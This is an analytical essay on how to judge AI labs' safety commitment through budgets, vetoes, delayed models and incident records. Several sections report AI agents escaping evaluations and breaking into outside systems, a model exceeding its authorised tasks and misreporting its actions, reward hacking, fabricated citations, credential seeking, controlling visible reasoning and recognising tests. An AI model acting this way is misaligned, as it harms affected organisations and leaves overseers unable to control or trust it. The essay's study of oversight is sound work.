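Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months, so a model can be in use well before the next report appears. If the company concludes that a new model for internal use poses much greater risks than earlier ones, it has up to 30 days to publish an analysis. At least 200 employees see the full reports and have a chance to object, but none of them has a veto.

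The reports can also be poor evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on AI systems automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. METR published its criticism in May, about three months after the report.

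Anthropic has to commission an outside review only when a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on her reading of METR's study of the company's progress, which Mowshowitz discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review, so one could still happen if the company wrongly decides that a model hasn't crossed the threshold.

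Governments can also get evidence too late. Britain's AI Security Institute could not check the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards before OpenAI released the model in April 2026. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that this left the public relying on the company's word.

### Evaluators inside the labs

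Embedded evaluators could help with this problem, since outside evaluators usually work under much tighter restrictions. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. In September, Altman promised to match the employee-like access that Amodei had offered.

Anthropic has gone further towards keeping that promise. The table compares its October agreement with METR to the terms OpenAI set in November for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The Anthropic details come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and the OpenAI details from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

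| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Work laptops, office space and tools roughly like those of its own risk teams | Selected models, data and records for each project |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Evaluators can talk to a limited set of people and can't read internal chat |
| Publishing | Anthropic can't block a report but can ask for removals in narrow categories | Terms vary, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

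The projects at OpenAI are also short. Apollo will have six people there for four months, and Transluce's first project lasts six weeks. METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but its first project covers a single large training run. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalls asking colleagues why OpenAI was still negotiating over access that Altman had already promised, and says nobody had a good answer.

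Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, evidence can go unpublished even though OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so, but they would not learn how serious the missing information was.

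Anthropic hasn't fully kept its promise either. Mowshowitz notes that it removed parts of METR's study of the company's progress, including the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. METR began that study before the October announcement, so different terms may have applied. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

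None of these evaluators can stop a model. Their findings help only if they reach someone who can, or embarrass a lab that goes ahead anyway. A second Transluce project, due in early 2027, may therefore be one of the most useful parts of OpenAI's plan. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions, which could show how often warnings change what the company does.

### Does authority need a budget?

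The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the accident partly to NASA's organisation. The shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who were supposed to check it, and those staff were not independent enough to challenge its managers.

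The board recommended both authority and resources for safety oversight. An independent technical authority would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every request to waive one. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The headquarters safety office would also have independent resources and direct authority over the programme's safety staff.

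The calculation at the start of this section shows why a lab's safety budget and a safety veto should be considered together. The table gives the proportion of dangerous models a lab would stop with a small or large budget, with and without a veto.

| | Small team (recognises 50%) | Large team (recognises 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Managers act on a quarter of warnings | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| The team has a veto | 50% | 90% |

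A bigger team adds only 10 percentage points when managers ignore most warnings, but 40 when the team has a veto. Authority and budget are therefore each more useful when the lab has the other. The veto makes the bigger difference here only because managers initially act on so few warnings. If they already acted on 90% of warnings, a veto would add little, and spending more on finding dangers could matter more.

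A further problem, not shown in the table, is that a team with a veto but too little money for careful tests will sometimes block safe models. Every false alarm costs the lab money and gives its leaders a reason to take the veto away. More money for testing would therefore help the team keep its veto as well as use it.

The Columbia board also cared about who controlled the money. A safety team can have a large share of the budget and still depend on the managers it is supposed to check, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did for compute. Anthropic's RSO has to oversee whether the scaling policy gets enough resources, which is a start, but the policy does not reserve a budget for this. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals and require its board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Together, these changes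 would come close to what the Columbia board recommended for NASA.

The comparison with NASA is limited because no rival was about to launch a shuttle in 2003. A lab that gives its safety staff a veto may fall behind less careful rivals. An independent safety authority, like a minimum share of resources for safety, may therefore work better if every frontier lab is required to have one.

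## Do delayed and withheld models show more than budgets do?

A lab may have the power to stop a model but never use that power. Its priorities become clearer when it has to sacrifice either safety or speed. Amodei defends Anthropic's record partly by citing such sacrifices, writing in November 2026 that at many points the company had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission.

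A delay is evidence of commitment only if a lab that cared only about profit would have been less likely to delay. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be committed to safety or indifferent to it, and that after a worrying result in a private test, a committed lab would delay the model 80% of the time and an indifferent lab 20% of the time. A delay should then raise the observer's estimate that the lab is committed from 50% to 80%. After a public scandal, though, even an indifferent lab has to worry about angry customers and regulators, so it might delay 80% of the time, compared with 95% for a committed lab. In that case, a delay should raise the estimate to only 54%.

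### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after an incident. The first followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

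The September pause was broader. An agent that was supposed to work offline had reached a public chatbot during training, and OpenAI stopped that training run about two and a half hours after its monitoring system raised the alarm. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company then halted training, evaluations and tool use by its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

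OpenAI probably lost a lot of research time to these pauses, but they are only modest evidence of commitment, since even a lab indifferent to safety would want to prevent more break-ins.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative, because it followed poor test results rather than a public incident involving that model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, but said in late September that it had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to cancel a release.

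But these flaws would also make GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to withhold it. However, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less prone to "laziness", or reducing its effort when a task became difficult. OpenAI therefore gave up some useful persistence by withholding the model.

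### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's longest delay involved Mythos, a group of models with strong hacking abilities. In an October reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, he wrote, it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence. He said Anthropic had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reprints the reply in full.

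Holding the model back is stronger evidence than a pause that follows a scandal, since Anthropic could have sold the model widely and apparently chose not to. But Anthropic may have given up less than the four months suggest. A lab can use a model in its own research while keeping it from the public, so it can lose revenue without losing all of its technical advantage. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices Amodei lists were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

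An earlier delay was much shorter but happened under obvious commercial pressure. In February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost ready for release, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that it might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and Amodei was completing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He postponed the release for further tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The delay was a small sacrifice, but the warning reached someone who could act on it before anything had gone wrong.

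In summer 2026 Anthropic also suspended some pre-release evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments after its models had gained access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Pausing the environments slows the development of new models. Suspending evaluations is harder to interpret, because it prevents another break-in but also leaves the lab knowing less about what its models can do.

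Meta has given the least detail. In September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting the industry did not need a general slowdown. The delay could have been a response to an incident Meta had disclosed the previous month, in which a Muse model hacked another company during a test. Outsiders can learn little from the delay without knowing how long it lasted or what Meta fixed.

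### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

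Some accounts confuse this with other decisions in the same essay. For example, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model. The essay describes three separate sacrifices:

- Anthropic postponed pretraining a model that did not yet exist.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse.
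- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

The essay does not date the last two precisely or give the number of weeks lost to them. The limit on internal use is notable because the lab gives up the research advantage it would keep by withholding a model only from customers.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. But the company is continuing its smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

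#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also test a rule for new models that advance the frontier. For 14 days after training such a model, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety, security and alignment research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally, Mynavi News reports. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before the company uses it to build the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, initially about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend.

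During the wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, so the lab loses only the speedup from the new one. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every 70 days, and each one makes capability researchers 20% faster than the last. In a 14-day wait, they would lose about as much work as they could do in 2.3 days with the new model. In a 60-day wait, they would lose about ten days' worth. The 14-day rule sets research back even less if the lab would have spent part of that time on safety tests anyway.

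### Comparing the decisions

The table compares the main decisions of 2026. The companies have mostly not said who made them. It is unclear, for example, who had the final say on GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas Amodei himself ordered the 2025 delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Decision | Trigger | Likely cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | Hacking abilities | Four months of wider sales and part of its lead | When general sales began, but not when the model was ready |
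| Anthropic halts some evaluations and training environments, summer | Models accessed outside systems | Slower testing and training | Testing partners could confirm that joint evaluations stopped |
| OpenAI pauses training, August | Attack on Hugging Face | At least two weeks of preparing models for release | Little beyond its own statements |
| OpenAI halts training and tool use, September | Agent reached the internet | Slower research and product development | Little beyond its own statements |
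| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor safety test results | Sales and a better ChatGPT and Codex | Whether the model went on sale, but not the test results |
| Meta delays a Muse model, disclosed in September | Safety and security concerns | Unknown | Little beyond Zuckerberg's statement |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining, November to January | A higher standard for security and alignment | At least six weeks, partly offset by other research | Neither the planned nor the actual start date |

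The Mythos and pretraining decisions look like the best evidence of commitment because no public incident forced either of them. They are also difficult to verify, and counting only fully verified sacrifices would leave almost none.

Even when a company cites evidence, outsiders may not be able to examine it. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not identify the evaluations. The results could have been much worse or only slightly worse, which would imply different levels of caution at OpenAI.

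### When labs didn't wait

A fair assessment should also include times when a lab could have delayed a model and didn't. The most recent case of testing being cut short appears to be GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026 without waiting for Britain's AI Security Institute to check its final safeguards. Five months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its priorities may have changed, or the problems with the later model may have been harder to ignore.

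Anthropic has a contrary case too. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models needed the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025 without publishing the detailed warning signs for ASL-4 that the original promise required. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version did define the dangerous capabilities that would require ASL-4.

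Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards than earlier models, so it didn't ignore the danger. But keeping its original promise might have required a delay, and Anthropic changed the promise instead. Counting only announced delays would miss this, because a lab that relaxes a rule in advance never has to announce that it prioritized speed.

Tech Trenches, a technology blog, points out that Anthropic kept releasing products while it called for a slower pace. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, shortly before the company's shares began trading. These releases show that Anthropic's restraint had limits, but they aren't evidence that it rushed testing. A lab can release a finished model safely while delaying the training of a stronger one.

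### Why counting delays can mislead

Labs delay models for many reasons besides safety. Anthropic planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but by November Amodei was saying only that it would arrive "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* connects the delay to the technical difficulties and disappointing results that other labs were also reporting. If Anthropic had described the delay as a safety decision, outsiders would have struggled to prove otherwise.

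A lab that prevents problems early may have fewer delays to announce. Suppose one lab checks its training environments carefully and loses two days to every repair. Another skips these checks, discovers a serious flaw just before release and delays the model for two months. The second lab makes the more dramatic sacrifice, but only because it was careless.

The number of models a lab delays has to be compared with the number that had serious problems, just as a safety budget has to be compared with total resources. If a careless lab has ten models with serious problems and delays four, while a careful lab has two and delays both, the careless lab has twice as many delays. But it delayed only 40% of its models with serious problems, while the careful lab delayed all of them. Outsiders usually hear about the delays but not about the problems that a lab decided to tolerate.

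Some sacrifices also never delay a release. Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block many legitimate requests from biologists, and that competitors respond by advertising their more permissive models. Anthropic loses customers every day because of this, but a count of delayed models would not include that loss.

### Can anyone check Anthropic's postponement?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The company also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to continue. For the 14-day wait, it draws the line between capability research and exempt safety research. The blog notes that the essay doesn't say whether anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of how the company used the new model.

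This objection is correct about the public evidence, but the essay can be compared with Anthropic's earlier prospectus. In that document, filed on 26 October, the company said it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model. This is almost certainly the same delay.

| | Prospectus, October | Essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than a month | At least six weeks |
| Reason | To protect the model's weights from theft | To protect the weights and improve alignment |
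| Context | A warning about risks to the business | An example of responsible practice |

Anthropic probably did not invent the delay for the essay, because it also disclosed the delay in its prospectus. As the blog acknowledges, a false statement there carries legal risk. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its capability gains and affect its revenue. This makes the disclosure more credible, because Anthropic had a reason to reassure them.

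But it was a small admission in a long list of risks, which takes up nearly a third of the 335-page filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies routinely disclose risks like these before selling shares. The filing also doesn't prove that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start the training run in November, since late chips or unfinished software could have delayed it too.

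The difference in the reasons matters more than the difference in length. Preventing theft protects the public, since thieves could remove a model's safeguards, but even a company indifferent to safety would have reason to do it. Improving alignment is better evidence of commitment, but it is prominent only in the later account. Anthropic may have left it out of the filing because investors care more about theft, or emphasised it in the essay because the public cares more about alignment.

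It is also somewhat unclear whether Anthropic will slow down by itself. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that, apart from embedding evaluators, the company would pace development only if the whole industry did. A month later Amodei presented the postponement and the 14-day wait as voluntary first steps. These steps are small enough to be compatible with the prospectus, because a delay of a few weeks doesn't commit Anthropic to keep slowing down while rivals don't.

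An embedded evaluator could settle much of this. Before the next training run, Anthropic could tell METR the planned start date, the chips it has reserved and the standards it must meet. METR could then confirm when the run began and whether the company had met those standards. It could also check logs during the 14-day wait to see which projects used the new model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for something similar after Anthropic's summer pauses, telling Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

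### What a delay costs compared with a safety budget

Amodei replies to sceptics that a lab that holds back a model really does lose revenue and some of its lead, whatever its motive. By a rough estimate, the financial loss can be large. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10%, and half of the increase would be left after the cost of serving customers. A six-week delay would then cost about $0.4 billion in profit.

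For comparison, Anthropic spent more on compute in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025. If it spends at least $14.6 billion over the year, devotes 60% of that to research and gives safety work 6% of the research compute, the safety compute costs at least $0.5 billion. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a six-week delay could cost almost as much as a year of safety compute, not counting the loss of a technical lead.

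A voluntary delay can therefore be stronger evidence of commitment than a few extra percentage points of safety budget. But the delay could cost the lab much less if customers buy the new model later, or if the lab can use the chips reserved for training elsewhere in the meantime. The lab might also gain from the delay. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulation that would burden smaller rivals, and a public sacrifice could make its proposals more persuasive. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this explanation, because companies usually shape regulation to their advantage slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is very public.

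Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches treats a rise that morning as a sign that the market saw no cost in waiting six weeks, but concedes that index funds also had to buy the shares that day. A simpler explanation is that five weeks earlier the prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, so investors had already had time to account for most of the cost.

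## Do labs that spend a larger share on safety have safer models?

Nobody can say yet, because only one frontier lab appears to have published its safety share. If a larger share reliably went with a safer model, customers and the public could use the share to help judge how safe a model is, even if the lab had chosen it only to please investors.

A researcher looking for a link would need safety shares from several labs, all measuring the same resource, calculated from the same total, and using the same rule for work that is only partly about safety. They would also need results from identical tests of every lab's models, preferably run by an outsider. The shares would have to come from well before the tests, because safety research takes time to affect a finished model.

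With only a handful of labs, a pattern could appear by luck. If three labs published their shares, there would be a 1 in 6 chance that ranking them by share gave the same order as ranking them by model safety, even if the two were unrelated. With five labs, the chance would be 1 in 120. Figures from each lab over time would help more, because a researcher could check whether a lab's models became safer after its share rose. Comparing each lab with itself would remove the effect of lasting differences between labs, such as size.

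Anthropic reported that 6% of its research compute went to safety, and no other lab seems to have published its own figure since. In the same week as Anthropic's report, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had behaved in worrying ways, according to Scripps News. These included hiding mistakes, making up a citation and looking for credentials the models had no permission to use. No industry standard requires either lab to publish both the share of resources it puts into safety and what goes wrong with its models.

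### The AI Safety Index

The closest thing to a common scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, publishes it about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. They graded against absolute standards, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas for an overall score on a scale where 4 is an A and 0 is an F.

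The table shows the overall results and the grades in two of the six areas. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks and harm that has already happened, and "existential safety" covers preparation for systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
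| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

None of the 37 indicators measures spending, compute or staff numbers, so resources affect the grades only indirectly. For example, reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly better marks for having dedicated safety teams. The institute did ask companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five of the nine answered its survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+".

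Anthropic's first place is what one would expect if a larger share led to more safety. Glass.ai's rough count implies that about 5% of Anthropic's staff work on safety, compared with about 3% at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI combined. But this compares one lab with a combined figure for three others, and Anthropic's leaders may care more about safety, which could explain both the staffing and the grade.

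The Index also mostly grades what companies do and disclose rather than how their models behave. Meta came fourth overall but did worse on current harms than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so companies with better practices and disclosures don't always have safer models. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety and has to assume companies' official reports are true.

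Mistral, which makes open models that anyone can download and modify, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The complaint is fair for some indicators, but Mistral also did badly on the safety benchmarks, which don't depend on what a company publishes about itself.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades take no account of that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

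### Giving every lab the same test

Putting all models through the same tests would be a better way to measure outcomes. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, has launched a tracker that does this with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports large differences between labs, but their ranking depends on the test.

One test measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. Another test measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on this test. Attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with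 94.3% for the worst model, which was from Nvidia.

A researcher who knew every lab's safety share would therefore still have to choose which test to compare it with. Google might seem to have neglected safety if the test were reward hacking, but to have taken it very seriously if the test were prompt injection.

Zico Kolter is Gray Swan's chief scientist and also chairs OpenAI's safety committee, so OpenAI's good result deserves some extra scrutiny. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's models did badly even though Gray Swan has developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, which is mildly reassuring about Gray Swan's independence.

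In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 looked better aligned than Claude Opus 4, while three other OpenAI models often looked somewhat worse than either Claude model tested. A single safety share for OpenAI could not explain why its own models differed so much. Anthropic said it wanted "broad impressions" rather than precise comparisons, partly because it had better access to its own models and more experience with them.

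Ordinary conversations might provide a fairer test. OpenAI ran its models on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured how often each type of misbehavior occurred. It then checked how well these rates predicted the rates in real use. The most common failures were about 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to rank two labs if one lab's models misbehave twice as often as the other's. OpenAI tested only its own models, though other labs could use the same conversations.

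### The incidents of 2026

Incidents are safety outcomes, and 2026 had several serious ones. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and got into Hugging Face's systems, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In September, an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot, and the company's monitoring system took 15 minutes to raise the alarm, Mint reports.

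The number of victims doesn't measure how much harm each break-in did or how many chances the models had to cause one. Anthropic's three victims therefore don't show that it is the more dangerous lab or that its safety work has failed.

A lab that runs more agents can have many more dangerous incidents, even if its agents are no more likely to cause them. Anthropic has roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any time, or about 5 million agent-hours a week if they run around the clock. If an agent did something dangerous once in every million hours, Anthropic would have about five incidents a week. A lab running 3,000 agents with the same incident rate would have about one every two weeks.

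Labs also find more problems when they look harder. Suppose the agents at two labs each overstep their limits 20 times in a year. One lab spends more on safety and has better monitoring, so it notices 16 of these cases, while the other notices 4. If both publish everything they find, the first lab will look four times as dangerous. Higher safety spending would then appear to go with worse behaviour, even though the agents at both labs overstepped their limits equally often.

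Some failures also appear only once the public starts using a model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI can find them by having a reasoning model study how users respond. A lab that has few customers or never runs such a search would have fewer failures to report.

Labs do not publish everything they find, so an incident count reflects how much a lab discloses as well as how safe its models are. A lab could improve its record just by disclosing less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that frontier labs are disclosing less, and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

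### Successive models from one lab

Comparing a lab's new model with its last one avoids some of these problems, because the company, its tests and its disclosure habits are more or less the same. OpenAI's researchers, for example, recorded much more safety work in September 2026 than in January. If extra effort quickly made models safer, OpenAI's later models should have done better.

The results are mixed. The first three rows of the table come from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the fourth from Digital Trends, and the last from OpenAI's account of GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

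| Newer and older model | What testers looked at | How the newer model did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Serious signs of misalignment in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks | About half as many |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Completing a simulated attack on targets outside its task | Worse (29.2% of runs, up from 6.3%) |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Altering its visible reasoning when told to | Worse (60.9% of cases, up from 16.1%) |
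| GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor | Staying within the limits users set | Worse |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra | Most alignment tests | Similar |

The third row counts as worse because researchers read a model's reasoning to check what the model is doing, and this check is less reliable if the model can control what its reasoning shows.

The first two rows come from different testers and situations, which may be why they seem to contradict each other. In the first test, OpenAI simulated its employees' everyday coding work. In the second, Britain's AI Security Institute simulated cybersecurity tasks that offered an opportunity to go too far.

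A more capable model can also do worse on the second kind of test even if it is no more likely to try to misbehave. Suppose an older model attempts a forbidden attack in 40% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, so it completes the attack in 4% of runs. If a newer model attempts the attack in 30% of runs but succeeds in 90% of those attempts, it completes the attack in 27% of runs. So a lab's models could become more dangerous even as its safety work improves.

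Skill probably doesn't fully explain Astra's results, though. The model completed far fewer attacks when the institute told it that anything not listed was off limits. It was just as skilled in both versions of the test, so the difference must have come from how it interpreted or obeyed its instructions.

Improvements are hard to interpret too. OpenAI has pointed out that training a model not to scheme (secretly pursue its own aims) might either remove the scheming or teach the model to hide it better, and both look like success from the outside. The problem is growing, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes the similar scores in the last row as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. That may be right, but a model's knowing that it is being tested doesn't prove that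 it behaves worse outside the test.

### When incidents cause the spending

Safety spending may prevent incidents, but labs also spend more on safety in response to incidents. OpenAI built a new monitoring system after a model designed for long tasks took misaligned actions inside the company. When OpenAI replayed some of the sessions involved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of those actions. The company also changed the model's training after discovering that the model remembered instructions less reliably in long sessions, according to IT Brief New Zealand. OpenAI also added monitoring after the Hugging Face attack.

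Safety work can look harmful when labs do more of it in response to incidents. Suppose two labs both have a safety share of 4%, and in one year the first has 20 incidents and the second has 5. The first lab responds by raising its share to 10% and has 12 incidents the next year, while nothing changes at the second. A comparison in the second year would show that the lab with the larger safety share had more than twice as many incidents, even though the extra spending may have prevented eight.

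Following the first lab over both years would avoid that mistake, but it might make the extra spending look more effective than it was. Labs tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year is often better anyway. If the first lab normally had 12 incidents a year, its extra spending might have achieved nothing.

The clearest evidence would come from a change in safety shares that was unrelated to how labs' models had been behaving, such as one forced by a compulsory minimum share. Labs below the minimum would have to raise their shares whether or not they had just had an incident, while labs above it could carry on as before. An outsider could give both groups' models the same tests before the rule took effect and again a year or two later. There are so few frontier labs that each group might have only two or three members, so the rule would have to improve safety a lot before anyone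 could be confident that it had worked.

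## Should the measure be capability work's share instead?

A compulsory minimum safety share would give labs a reason to raise the share they report without doing more safety work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to improve the number itself. Several recent proposals would instead limit the share of compute that goes to capability work, mainly to slow AI development. Such a limit would avoid some of the problems of a safety target, but labs could game it too.

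### Raising the number without raising safety

The cheapest method is to relabel mixed work as safety work. Other methods would work even if an auditor classified every project correctly.

Suppose a lab has to give safety work 20% of its chip-hours, and its old chips do a quarter as much work per hour as its new ones. If safety researchers get only old chips and everyone else gets only new ones, safety researchers have 20% of the chip-hours but less than 6% of the computing power.

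A lab could also raise safety's share by using idle chips. It might use 5 of its 100 units of compute for safety work and leave 7 idle because of repairs and gaps between jobs. Running the same safety tests repeatedly on the idle chips could raise its safety share from 5% to 12%. No other team would lose compute it wanted, so the increase would be almost no evidence of the lab's priorities.

A lab could also raise safety's share by shrinking the total. If 6 of its 100 units of research compute go to safety and it pays a contractor to do 40 units of its capability work elsewhere, safety's share rises from 6% to 10%.

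All of this can happen under an honest chief executive. A manager who has to reach 20% will tend to approve weak safety proposals and classify doubtful cases as safety work.

### NATO's spending targets

Military alliances have the same problem. In 2014, NATO's members agreed to move towards spending 2% of GDP on defence within a decade. NATO estimates that only three members spent that much in 2014, and that every member with armed forces did in 2025. Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably explains much of the increase, but the target gave governments a specific figure to debate.

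Even so, the share is a poor guide to military strength. NATO counts military pensions as defence spending, and Greece was already above 2% in 2014 while spending most of its defence budget on personnel.

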